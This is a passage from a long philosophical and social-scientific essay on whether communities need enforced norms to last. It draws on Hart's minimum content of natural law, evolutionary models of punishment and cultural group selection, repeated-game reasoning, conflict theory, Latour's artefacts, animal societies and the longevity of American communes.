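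The legal theorist Martin Krygier raised a different objection in 1982, that Hart's truisms were individualist and "pre-sociological" (quoted in Sherwin 1986, *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*). All societies have rules about incest, kinship and marriage, and individuals' wish to survive does not obviously explain them. These rules may be universal without being necessary, but Krygier's objection does point to a gap in Hart's list. Hume had noted that children are helpless for years and need their parents to cooperate. A group of adults could keep all of Hart's rules and still die out within a lifetime because they neglected their babies. Parental love may prevent this without any rule, but a community can outlast its present members only if something ensures that children grow up.

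### How much the minimum leaves open

Hart's argument supports having some rule about property, but it doesn't settle whether land should be divided into private plots or kept as common pasture. Hart thought that people's aims beyond survival vary too much to make many further rules necessary, so he could hold this view and still reject Devlin's. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller accused him of making survival the core of all human striving. Starr (1984) replies in *Law and Morality in H.L.A. Hart's Legal Philosophy* that Hart made no such claim. Hart chose survival because it is a modest aim that nearly everyone shares.

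In *On Hart's Ways*, Finnis (2007) objects more generally that Hart's supposedly neutral description of law relies on unstated judgments about what is good and bad for people. Hart can answer this fairly easily here, because he needs only the fact that people want to live, whether or not they are right to. But the argument then has less force when people care more about something else than about staying alive. For example, members of a sect who would rather die than break a religious rule will not abandon it because it endangers them.

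Sherwin objects that Hart's minimum secures order but nothing moral. Officials could run a system that met it entirely for their own benefit, and a wish to survive might even seem to justify a condemned man in killing his executioner. Another critic, Hoffmaster, had found a principle of fairness in Hart's concern about free riders, but Sherwin replies that wanting to survive does not by itself give anyone a reason to care about others. Sherwin is right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who wants the five facts to show that a government deserves obedience. It matters less for whether a community will last, since people can keep a rule for years out of self-interest.

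Hart did not think the rules had to protect everyone. He pointed to slave societies, where free people could carefully respect one another's interests while treating slaves as property. A system needs enough willing supporters to coerce the rest, but the people they coerce may outnumber them. Hart thought a system would fail to provide the minimum protection only if it protected nobody, not even the slave-owners.

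Rough equality does not prevent slavery, because it holds between individuals. One master is not much stronger than one slave, but masters who can rely on each other are much stronger than slaves whom they keep from organising. The rules masters follow among themselves therefore help make slavery possible. Hart recognised that such a system may become increasingly repressive and unstable. He also thought the people it left unprotected would have no reason to obey except fear, and every moral reason to revolt.

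## The evolutionary argument that enforced norms help groups outlast others

Hart explained why people have reason to want rules against violence and theft, but not how such rules survive when individuals can often do better by breaking them. Evolutionary theorists treat this as part of a wider puzzle about why humans still help their groups even when it harms their own interests. A behaviour spreads if the people who practise it have more children or if others copy them more often, so this kind of helping should have died out.

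Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accept that kinship and returned favours explain cooperation in many species, but they cite models in which neither is likely to sustain cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, explains why returning favours works badly in larger groups. Suppose ten people each agree to cooperate as long as all the others do. If one cheats, the other nine can respond only by withdrawing their own cooperation, which hurts them as well as the cheat. A fine or a beating hurts only the cheat, so Sripada thinks people keep to moral norms because of punishment.

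### Who pays for punishment

Someone has to punish overgrazers, though, and each herder would rather leave it to the others. A herder who keeps to the limit but never confronts an overgrazer gets the same pasture with less trouble. Theorists call her a second-order free rider because she helps preserve the pasture but doesn't help enforce the limit. If people copy whoever is doing best, they will gradually stop punishing, and then herders will again gain by overgrazing.

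Henrich and Boyd find three common answers unsatisfactory. The first is that the state punishes, but people cooperated before there were states, and still do where the state has little influence. The second assumes that punishing others doesn't disadvantage the punisher, but even a tiny disadvantage brings the problem back. The third is that people punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd call this reasoning cogent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick".

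Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had worked out a version of this last answer in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, people meet in groups of *n*. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares. The cooperator gets back only *b*/*n*, which is less than *c*, so defecting is tempting. Members can then punish each other, which lowers the punisher's payoff by *k* and the target's by *p*. After each round, the group meets again with probability *w*.

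Boyd and Richerson first considered punishers, who cooperate and punish anyone who does not, alongside easy-going people, who cooperate but never punish, and reluctant cooperators, who defect until someone punishes them. Suppose one punisher joins a group of reluctant cooperators. She bears the cost of punishing all of them in the first round, but from then on everyone cooperates and she gets *b* − *c* each time. If nobody makes mistakes, punishing pays her overall when

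(*b* − *c*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) > *k*(*n* − 1) + *c* − *b*/*n*,

where *w*/(1 − *w*) is the number of further rounds she can expect. So in a small group that stays together for a long time, it can be worth one person's while to discipline everyone else. But the others do better still, because they enjoy the same cooperation without paying to enforce it. Punishers therefore remain a minority, and in large groups the cost of punishing so many people is likely to be too high.

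### Cooperation, or anything else

Boyd and Richerson then added moralists, who cooperate, punish anyone who does not cooperate, and also punish anyone who fails to punish when they should. The logic is easiest to see in a single round in which everyone starts as a moralist. A member who stops cooperating saves *c* − *b*/*n* but loses *p* to each of the *n* − 1 others. A member who cooperates but refuses to punish an offender saves *k* and loses *p* to each of the remaining *n* − 2. Neither gains by departing from the rule if

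(*n* − 1)*p* > *c* − *b*/*n* and (*n* − 2)*p* > *k*.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. A herder who holds back loses 2 and produces 5 for the village, or 0.5 for each herder, so if they all hold back, each ends up with 3. They fine anyone who overgrazes and anyone who won't fine an overgrazer. Each fine takes 1 from the person fined and 0.5 from the person imposing it. A herder who overgrazes saves 1.5 but loses 9 in fines from the other nine. One who holds back but won't fine an overgrazer saves 0.5 but loses 8 in fines. So everyone has reason to keep to the limit and to enforce it.

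Now suppose the village instead has a custom of wearing heavy iron collars. A collar lowers the wearer's payoff by 2 and benefits nobody, so *b* is zero. A herder who takes it off gains 2 but loses 9 to punishment. All ten therefore keep their collars on, although each would be better off by 2 if the custom disappeared. The "anything else" in the paper's title refers to customs like this one. Punishment can keep a custom in place whether or not it benefits the group. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, also credit this result to Boyd and Richerson. Sripada suggests that it may help explain why moral codes differ so much between societies.

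Fowler (2005) studied a model in which people can also stay out of the joint project and receive a small fixed payoff. This option should limit which customs can last, so harmful norms probably last longest where leaving is hard. The villagers, for example, would presumably leave if they could live elsewhere without collars.

The model explains how moralists stay common better than how they become common. A lone moralist among nine overgrazers would lose 1.5 by holding back and 4.5 by fining the others, and in a single round she would gain nothing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that earlier models made it look harder than it is for moralists to become common, because they assumed that people punish without coordinating. In practice, people often punish a free rider together when it is worthwhile.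 A herder who waits until several neighbours are ready to join her avoids most of the danger of acting alone.

Punishers may also gain personally. Raihani and Bshary note that the person punished and anyone watching may treat the punisher better in future. But in laboratory games, people pay to punish even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again.

Henrich and Boyd's own solution relies on people's tendency to copy the majority as well as the successful. They give copying the majority a weight between 0 and 1. Without punishment, this weight would have to exceed 0.5 to keep people cooperating, and a society that conformist would hardly ever adopt better ways of doing things. Much less conformity is enough to keep people punishing, because when almost everyone cooperates, there is rarely anyone to punish, and a person who doesn't punish gains very little. The weight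 then needs to be only about *ek*/*p*, where *e* is how often people who mean to cooperate fail to. If the herders fail one time in twenty, this comes to 0.05 × 0.5/1, or 0.025.

People have even fewer occasions to punish non-punishers, so the weight conformity needs keeps falling at each further level. However weak the tendency to conform, it is strong enough at some level, and the chain can stop there. This answers the regress only if people copy the majority even when doing so leaves them slightly worse off.

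### Competition between groups

If punishment can hold almost any custom in place, something else has to explain why so many customs are useful. The usual proposal is cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that have them survive, grow or are copied more than other groups. One village might settle on a grazing limit and another on iron collars. Each custom is an equilibrium, so neither village changes from within, but the village that limits grazing has good pasture and may take over the other's land or attract its young people.

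Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains why proponents base this argument on culture instead of genes. People often move between groups and take their genes with them, which soon evens out genetic differences between the groups. But cultural differences remain when newcomers adopt the local customs or neighbours punish those who ignore them.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives the example of two norms about stealing livestock. The first forbids stealing from anyone who keeps the norm, and the second forbids stealing only from relatives. People with the second norm keep robbing each other, and over time they may have fewer children, move away or adopt their neighbours' norm. One person cannot switch alone, because he would be breaking the local norm and would get little in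 return. The first norm's benefit to the group is part of what keeps it going, which is the kind of feedback Elster asked for.

Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tested how people behave when their group's survival is at stake. In groups of four, 168 students at the University of Valencia played ten rounds of a game. Each round, players divided 50 units between a private account and a group account, and each unit in the group account paid half a unit to every member. In ordinary groups, players gave 35% to the group account. They gave 92% when they knew that the lowest-earning third of groups would be excluded from the next ten rounds. They gave 42% when they were only told how their group ranked, and 36% when the threat was to exclude the lowest-earning individuals instead. After the lowest-earning groups had been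 excluded and the threat was over, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% to 28% in ten rounds.

These effects are large, but the students were responding to a threat they had been told about. Cultural group selection would work even if nobody noticed it, because groups with bad customs would disappear. The experiment shows that people cooperate more when their group might not last, which could lead them to adopt useful norms deliberately.

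### New Guinea, Kenya and Maine

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups die out. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that their estimates range from 1.6% to 31.3% of groups per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared per generation. A clan typically disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

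If a custom protects a group completely, groups without it disappear at the median rate of 16.7% per generation, and the survivors of both kinds split to fill the gaps, then the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it grows by a factor of about 1.2 per generation. The custom would take 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from one group in ten to nine in ten. Soltis and colleagues put the time at 500 to 1,000 years. The process would usually be slower, because no real custom protects a group completely and some groups die out through bad luck. It cannot explain customs that spread within a few decades, although groups that copy successful neighbours could change much faster.

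Turchin adds that New Guinea's clans often died out but its cultures rarely did. This matters because a war between two clans with the same customs does not make any custom more common. When a Mae Enga clan ended as an organisation, most of its members survived and presumably kept living under very similar norms.

Handley and Mathew looked for traces of this kind of selection in northern Kenya. They interviewed 793 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock, compete for grazing and water, and sometimes raid one another. They asked 759 of them about 49 norms. Differences between clans or territorial sections of the same people accounted for at most 6% of the variation in answers, while differences between peoples accounted for 9% to 21%. Genetic differences between groups are much smaller. In a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic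 Republic of Congo, they accounted for at most 0.2% of genetic variation.

Handley and Mathew also used 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm someone, such as an injured man on his way to hospital. They varied which group this person belonged to and asked participants whether the character should cooperate. If selection acts on groups with different norms, people should be most willing to cooperate with those whose norms resemble their own, and the participants were. When the difference in norms between the two groups rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted chance that a participant would favour cooperating fell by almost half.

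The main difficulty is that groups living further apart also differed more in their norms (a correlation of 0.93), so it is hard to separate the effects of culture and distance. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best and were less closely tied to distance (0.63). This helps but doesn't settle the matter. What people say about a story may also differ from what they do. The Rendille were an exception, as they favoured cooperating with the Samburu more than with other Rendille clans. The Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu as allies, and Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this norm by discussion.

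Maine has a longer historical record. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017) describes "harbor gangs", groups of eight to about fifty boats that each defend a stretch of sea. The law requires only a state licence to set traps, but in practice a newcomer also needs the gang's acceptance. Members warn intruders and then damage or destroy their traps, which is illegal and invites retaliation. The whole gang benefits, but only a few members take the risks. These are often younger men, while older members with more prestige get some of the best fishing spots.

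Individuals and families once controlled the water near their land. Competition made this unworkable in the early twentieth century, and fishermen began to defend larger areas together. Around 1960, men from upper Muscongus Bay started fishing at the mouth of the bay, which other harbours claimed. The two sides cut each other's traps for years, and the newcomers eventually turned the mouth of the bay into a shared area. Waring and Acheson count this as selection between groups, because a gang with an aggressive strategy gained at its neighbours' expense.

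The case shows that groups with different customs compete and that the results matter to them. It is weaker evidence that customs spread through this competition. Waring and Acheson found no direct evidence that gangs copied each other's tactics, though they think it extremely likely. Conservation also involved a good deal of deliberate planning. In the 1970s, after the state legislature had repeatedly failed to limit the number of traps, fishermen on four islands set limits of their own. A 1995 state law then created seven zones whose elected councils could adopt limits.

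### Kitcher on failures of altruism

The philosopher Philip Kitcher puts the origin of norms much earlier, in small bands of early humans. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that our ancestors cared about one another enough to live together, but not reliably enough to do so easily. Someone might share food with a friend one day and ignore the friend's hunger the next, a lapse Kitcher calls an altruism failure. Chimpanzees have similar lapses and spend hours grooming each other to repair the damage. Kitcher thinks the need for such repair limited how large a band could grow and how much its members could do together.

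In his account, people relieved the strain by developing normative guidance, the ability to follow a rule even when they wanted to do something else. At first they may have obeyed mainly from fear of punishment. Later they also came to feel guilt or respect for the rule, and belief in all-seeing gods helped deter people when no neighbour was watching. Members of a band discussed the rules on roughly equal terms. Different bands tried different rules, and the more successful codes spread.

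Kitcher starts from something close to Hart's fact of limited altruism, but he describes a problem that people in such a band would have felt every day. This gives them a motive to invent rules, a motive that the models of punishment don't include. On this account, norms could also be useful without war between groups, by making a band less quarrelsome. The account is hard to test because early conversations left no record, and Kitcher offers it largely as a possible history. Chimpanzee groups last without anything like a discussed code, so the account shows at most that humans needed norms to live in larger or more cooperative groups.

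### Conformists, planners and strangers

Smith accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people adopt their group's norms as unquestioningly as many of the models require. He argues that people judge norms and, where they can, reshape them to suit themselves. Because people often do well when their group does well, especially in a conflict, self-interest will often lead them to norms that help the group. The Maine trap limits and the Rendille's alliance with the Samburu both fit this account well. When people design norms deliberately, useful ones can appear without selection between groups, and in much less than 600 years. Selection can still act on these norms, because groups that invent rules on purpose can lose to groups that invented better ones.

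Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, question the role of conformity more directly. They cite models in which copying the majority makes costly helping harder to evolve, and experiments in which people copy others only when it seems worthwhile. They also point to studies that found as much variation in cooperation within a culture as earlier researchers had found between cultures, apparently because of local conditions. Handley and Mathew later partly answered this last point by sampling several clans from each people and still finding larger differences in norms between peoples than between clans. However, Gomila's *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* reports that fieldwork in two ethnically diverse regions failed to confirm two of the theory's central predictions.

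Researchers also disagree about why people help strangers they will never meet again. Some proponents of cultural group selection think this disposition evolved because it helped groups compete. Raihani and Bshary offer simpler explanations. If you wrongly treat a future partner as a passing stranger, you may lose years of cooperation, whereas a small kindness to a real stranger takes little effort. Helping is also a way to find out who will help in return. They add that players in an anonymous experiment have no particular reason to think the others belong to their own group. These are good objections to one account of human kindness, but they have less bearing on whether groups with enforced norms last longer.

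Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, suggest another reason why people might punish even when it leaves them worse off. If others know that someone will take revenge even at a loss to himself, they are less likely to cheat him, so he may seldom have to take revenge. The disposition can therefore benefit him overall, even if it looks irrational once someone has cheated, and this doesn't require competition between groups. They also point out that when groups compete mainly with similar neighbours, a cooperative group gains partly through the losses of other cooperative groups. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for group selection to spread cooperation that leaves individuals worse off.

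Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), who support the theory, wrote that selection between tribes could not by itself explain human cooperation, because there is much conflict within tribes and people also cooperate on a far larger scale than the tribe.

### Useful norms and stable norms

Some enforced norms quite plausibly help groups outlast others. A village that defends its pasture together and stops its own members from ruining it will probably outlast one that does neither, whether its norms came from selection, planning or luck. But a village without such norms might last for centuries if it had plenty of grass and no dangerous neighbours.

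Selection between groups also favours whatever helps a group against its rivals, which may be bad for everyone else. In Kenya, the norms that best predicted cooperation were about raiding. Among the Turkana, a warrior's age-mates may beat and fine him for cowardice. Such a norm can help the Turkana take cattle and grazing land from their neighbours, but some of the young men who obey it die.

Competition between groups removes bad norms slowly, and only where some other group has better ones. If every village in a valley requires people to wear iron collars, the norm puts no village at a disadvantage to its neighbours, and a herder who takes hers off is still fined.

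## The case that order is possible without norms

The sociological argument for norms depended on the premise that self-interest and force cannot keep a society in order for generations. Some critics think self-interest and force are enough. Others think physical objects, markets or instincts produce much of the order that sociologists credit to norms.

### Self-interest over many seasons

Ada and Ben both overgraze if they choose only once, but real neighbours share a pasture year after year. Suppose each values next season's payoff at a fraction *w* of this season's, the season after at *w*², and so on, because they are impatient or one of them may leave. Suppose also that each holds back until the other overgrazes, then overgrazes every season after that.

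If neither ever overgrazes, each gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A herder who overgrazes gets 5 now and 1 in every later season, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is therefore at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one half. If *w* is simply the chance that they will share the pasture for another season, even odds are just enough. When *w* is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14.

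Ada doesn't have to think that cheating is wrong, or care what the neighbours say. She doesn't have to sacrifice anything to punish Ben either, because once she expects him to overgraze, overgrazing is her best choice too. But this works only if neither of them knows which season will be their last. If they knew, they would both overgraze in that season whatever had happened before, so they would have nothing to lose by overgrazing in the season before it, and so on back to the first.

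People do respond to these incentives. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments in which players distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not. They also point out that large temptations may be rare even between people who meet every day. Suppose Ada and Ben have a *w* of 0.9 per year, but a chance to make a fortune by betraying each other comes only once every ten years. The weight on the next such chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, which is too low to prevent betrayal by itself. They might lend each other tools for decades and then cheat each other over a land sale, unless the everyday favours they would lose are worth enough to stop them.

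Raihani and Bshary suggest getting round this by dividing a large exchange into small ones. If Ben buys a hundred bales of hay but pays for ten at a time, Ada can cheat him out of only ten. They also note that some joint tasks are not prisoner's dilemmas. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow. Each would like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay there all night. A driver who expects the other to do nothing will therefore dig, even if they will never meet again.

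Ada can also leave Ben and share a pasture with someone else, which evolutionary theorists call partner choice. The option to leave does not deter cheating by itself, because a herder who found a new trusting partner every season would get 5 each time, while honest herders got 3. But suppose a known cheat has to graze poor land alone, earning 1 a season, before anyone will take him on. If he waits one season for each new partner, he averages 3, the same as an honest herder, and if he waits two, he averages about 2.3. So partner choice deters cheating when cheats have trouble finding new partners, usually because people talk about them.

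Two people can therefore cooperate for a long time without a norm, but this is harder for a village. If each herder overgrazes by accident in one season out of twenty, two herders will avoid a lapse in about 90% of seasons, ten herders in 60% and fifty herders in 8%. If all fifty stopped cooperating after any breach, their cooperation would probably not last a year. They could be more forgiving, but then they would need some shared idea of how much to forgive. *Social Norms & Law* (O'Donnell, 2007) describes a similar conclusion by the political theorist Russell Hardin, who thought self-interest strongly supports promise-keeping between pairs and in small groups, but only weakly supports trustworthiness in a large society.

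Self-interest can also sustain patterns other than mutual restraint. Ada and Ben could both overgraze for ever. They could take turns to overgraze, and average 2.5 each. Or Ben could always hold back while Ada overgrazed every fourth season, so that she averaged 3.5 and he averaged 2.25. If they both care enough about the future, even this last arrangement can continue, because Ben would get only 1 if it broke down. They can't tell from the payoffs which arrangement to adopt. The economist Kaushik Basu, whom O'Donnell quotes, calls a norm that settles this choice an "equilibrium-selection norm". His example is a village where people help a neighbour in need and expect the same help when their own luck turns.

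A critic can answer that precedent or chance may settle it. That seems right for Ada and Ben, who might carry on with whatever they did first. But if Ben thinks 2.25 is too little and overgrazes to get better terms, Ada has to decide whether he is bargaining or cheating. They can more easily avoid a permanent quarrel if they already agree on what counts as a breach.

### Force and dependence

Conflict theorists hold that societies consist of groups with opposed interests, and that order usually means some of these groups dominate the others. The German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf argued in 1959 that societies hold together because some of their members coerce others. Karl Marx had emphasised dependence as well as violence. A worker who owns no land or tools has to work for someone who does in order to eat, even if nobody threatens him with force.

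Suppose a landlord owns the only well in a valley. His tenants may think the rent is outrageous and still pay it for thirty years, because they have no other water. Such dependence explains how people can live together in reasonable order while disagreeing about whether the arrangement is fair, which Parsons's theory does not easily explain. Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) that the lower classes in feudal and early capitalist Europe mostly did not share their rulers' beliefs, and that these beliefs did more to unite the rulers themselves.

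But the landlord can't hold the well by himself. Say he has ten guards, and each would feel better by 2 if he refused to turn thirsty families away. A guard who refuses loses 5 if all the others obey orders and punish him, and proportionally less if only some do. He will obey if he expects more than two in five of the others to obey. So the guards all obey if everyone expects obedience, and they all refuse if everyone expects a mutiny. A rumour might move them from one outcome to the other.

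So the landlord's power depends on what his guards expect of one another. This doesn't prove that the guards need to believe in their orders, since each might obey only because he is afraid of the rest. Suppose, though, that five of them would never desert their comrades. Each of the other five can then count on at least five of his nine colleagues, which is more than two in five, so he obeys too and the rumour no longer works. The five loyal guards needn't approve of the landlord or the rent, as long as they think desertion is shameful.

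I think this is the best answer to conflict theory, because it accepts that most people in the valley may obey without believing in anything. But it is only a claim about stability, and a gang of guards held together by fear could still last for years if no rumour started.

### Doors, seat belts and prices

The anthropologist Shirley Strum has studied wild baboons in Kenya for more than fifty years. According to Scientia's *Learning from baboons* (2025), she was the first to suggest that their society does not rest on male aggression, and that both sexes get much of what they want through relationships. In *Redefining the social link* (1987), she and the French sociologist Bruno Latour used baboons to ask what holds any society together. They argue that its members make the society by continually negotiating and testing which alliances will hold. Baboons have little besides their bodies and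 social skills to do this with, so they have to keep doing it. Humans can also use objects and symbols. For example, a herder who builds a wall does not have to stand in the field every night to keep out his neighbour's cows.

The contrast is slightly overstated, since female baboons usually inherit their rank from their mothers and may keep it for life. But it supports a serious alternative to the sociological argument, which is that human societies may last longer than baboon alliances because humans have more things, not because they have stronger norms.

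Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, argues that sociologists look for moral rules strong enough to hold people together and fail to find them because they overlook machines. One of his examples is a door in a Paris building that visitors kept leaving open in winter. The managers could try to train every visitor to close it. They could hire a porter, which would leave only one person to discipline, but he might fall asleep or wander off. Or they could fit a spring that closes the door after each visitor, so that keeping it shut no longer depends on visitors following a rule.

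A door-closer doesn't remove the need for rules altogether. A strong spring slams the door, so regular visitors learn to keep their distance from the person in front, and newcomers get bloody noses. When the door-closer in Paris broke down, people had to rely on a norm again, and somebody put up a notice asking them, for God's sake, to keep the door closed.

Latour's other main example is a car that keeps reminding its driver to wear a seat belt. He imagines engineers wiring the belt to the ignition so that the car won't start unless the belt is fastened. In his story, this annoys him so much that he has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. A built-in constraint, a design feature meant to make an action impossible, therefore works only as long as people can't or won't remove it. Latour says that engineers build prescriptions into such devices, meaning behaviour that the devices impose on their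 users. So the belt may replace the driver's norm, but this doesn't explain why the engineers, the mechanic and the police do their parts. Some may be following norms, and others may just want to be paid.

Markets and bureaucracies can also coordinate people who share few rules. If a drought makes hay scarce, its price goes up, and herders a hundred miles apart sell some of their cows, even though nobody has told them how many to keep and some of them haven't heard about the drought. In 1964 the British sociologist David Lockwood distinguished social integration from system integration. Mouzelis (2008), in *Social and system integration*, explains that for Lockwood social integration meant "the orderly or conflictual relationships between the actors", and system integration meant how well the parts of a society fit together. A society can have either kind of integration without the other.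 For example, workers and employers may loathe each other in an economy that works.

Lockwood used the distinction to criticize both sides. The reference entry *social integration and system integration* explains that he thought conflict theorists paid too much attention to struggles between groups, while theorists like Parsons paid too much to the relations between institutions. Neither approach could explain social change alone.

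Habermas developed a related idea in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He distinguished the lifeworld, the background of shared meanings people rely on when they talk and reach agreement, from systems such as the economy and state administration. People integrate the lifeworld by reaching an understanding with one another, whereas money and power coordinate what people do in a system whether or not they agree. He called the market "norm-free sociality", but he did not think a society could consist only of systems. *Habermas Nachrufe* (2026), a collection of obituaries, quotes his definition of society as a system that must meet the conditions for maintaining lifeworlds.

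Calling even the market "norm-free" is an exaggeration, since Durkheim's point about contracts also applies to the sale of hay. O'Donnell cites Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit, who argue that both markets and law depend on "a regime of robust supportive norms". Perkmann (1998), in *Social integration and system integration*, argues that the influence runs both ways. People often act to control how a system performs, and their conflicts and cooperation change the institutions it relies on. For instance, if tenants refuse to recognise the landlord's ownership of the well, the market in water changes.

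None of this shows how many norms a market needs. Courts and contracts can replace some of them, and a trader may deliver the hay only because she wants repeat business. *The mess we are in*, a 2020 conference paper, argues that bureaucracy has turned into "anormative social regulation" and links this to the fragmentation of societies worldwide. If so, regulation without norms is possible but does not hold people together very well. This is hard to test because so much else changed over the same forty years.

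### Bees, baboons and chimpanzees

Many animals live in groups that last for generations, apparently without rules. The usual explanation is kinship. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W.D. Hamilton expressed the condition for this as *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two animals are related, *b* is what the relative gains and *c* is what the helper loses.

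Honeybees police one another very effectively without norms or any need to understand why they do it. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. Francis Ratnieks explained in 1988 why natural selection would favour this. A worker's gene has a 1/4 chance of also appearing in a son of the queen. Its chance of appearing in a son of another worker is 1/8 + 1/(4*m*), where *m* is the number of males the queen has mated with, assuming they father equal shares of the workers. If the queen has mated with ten males, this second chance is 0.15. A worker that destroys other workers' eggs leaves more room for the queen's sons, and so helps to spread her own genes.

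Kinship doesn't always produce cooperation, even among close relatives. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe one reason, which biologists call the cancellation effect. If an animal helps a related neighbour raise more young, those young then compete for food with the young of other relatives nearby. The helper's genes lose through those relatives what they gained through the neighbour. Helping can spread only if animals compete with individuals less closely related to them than the ones they help.

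A human town would be difficult to run on this principle. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that members of a hunter-gatherer group are about as closely related as chimpanzees or gorillas in a group, and that humans don't have more repeated encounters with one another than other primates do. Yet humans cooperate more, and often with non-relatives. The hive is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every lasting society needs norms, but it doesn't show that humans could manage without them.

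Whether other primates have norms is disputed. In Bioneers' *The Golden Rule, Before Humans*, Strum says that baboons follow something like the Golden Rule, and communicate it through their behaviour because they have no language. A sceptic could say that the baboons are like Ada and Ben, who treat each other well because they will meet again tomorrow. The behaviour of bystanders helps distinguish these explanations. Katrin Riedl and colleagues reported in 2012 that chimpanzees often retaliated against a thief who took their own food, but did not punish one who robbed another chimpanzee. This looks more like revenge than the enforcement of a shared rule.

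Other evidence gives more support to the idea that animals have norms. In 2006, Jessica Flack and colleagues reported an experiment in which they temporarily removed a few high-ranking males from a captive group of pigtailed macaques. These males normally broke up other monkeys' fights. Without them, the remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners. So monkeys who intervene in others' fights can matter a great deal to their society. But a male who breaks up a fight may simply dislike the disturbance rather than be enforcing a norm.

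Researchers could avoid deciding what the monkeys think by asking only whether the pattern is a normative regularity in Westra and Andrews's sense. But bees also seem to meet this standard, since a worker gains little by laying eggs that her sisters will eat.

### How broad a norm is

Much of the disagreement depends on how "norm" is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many game theorists define a norm broadly, as an equilibrium. The political scientist Robert Axelrod counted any regular pattern of behaviour as a norm if people who depart from it get punished. Hart's definition is narrower, because it requires members to accept the rule as a standard. The cases above involve norms under some of these definitions but not others.

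| | Equilibrium | Pattern backed by punishment | Rule accepted as a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two herders who hold back only to keep the other cooperating | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Guards who obey only from fear of each other | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herders who buy less hay when the price rises | Yes | No | No |
| Worker bees that eat each other's eggs | Yes | Yes | No |

The case of the two herders is unclear because, according to the encyclopedia, the same action is both the offence and the penalty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An observer who sees Ada overgraze can't tell whether she is punishing Ben or cheating him. Axelrod's definition has other problems. It would count a ban on naked sunbathing as a norm even if people obeyed it only to avoid a fine, and it would leave out norms that people can break without being punished.

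If every equilibrium is a norm, almost no lasting community could lack norms. The claim that communities need norms to last then means little more than that a way of living together lasts when its members have no reason to depart from it. The claim is much more informative on Hart's definition, but the hive is a clear exception, and a pair of calculating herders could be another. A defender can reply that the claim was only ever about human communities too large for everyone to watch everyone else. That restriction is reasonable, and evidence could still refute the narrower claim.

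Someone defending the claim that communities need norms can't reasonably change the definition of "norm" partway through the argument. If they count the guards' fear of one another as a norm, they can say that even a tyranny needs norms, but they can't use that to support Parsons's conclusion that people have to believe in the rules they live by.

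## Evidence from human communities that lasted or failed

Researchers can't directly test whether communities need norms to last, because nobody has found a community without them. Even the Ik evidently still had rules of sharing, since they went to great trouble to avoid them. Researchers therefore compare communities that have more norms, or stricter ones, with communities that have fewer. These comparisons can show that some norms help a community last, but not what would happen without any, just as comparing people who sleep six hours with people who sleep eight doesn't show how long anyone could live without sleep.

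### American communes

Communes are convenient to study because they usually have a founding date, a known membership and a recorded end. In *Commitment and Social Organization*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1968) argued that a commune needs its members to stay, to care about one another and to accept its control over their conduct. She compared thirty communes founded in the United States between 1780 and 1860, and counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years. Nine did, including the Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect. The successful communes generally demanded much more of their members, such as handing over their property, wearing a uniform or giving up alcohol.

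Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, summarise several criticisms of this work. One is that Kanter recorded a commune as celibate if it had ever practised celibacy, even temporarily. This matters because a commune that lasts longer has more time to adopt rules. Suppose every commune adopted one new requirement every five years, and none of them made any difference. A commune that lasted thirty years would have six requirements and one that lasted five years would have one, so strictness would appear to prolong a commune's life. Another critic, John Hall, reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988 and found that members' commitment was closely related to a common ethnic background and shared religious belief. Many of the longest-lived communes were sects that had emigrated from Europe together, and their members might have stayed together under looser rules.

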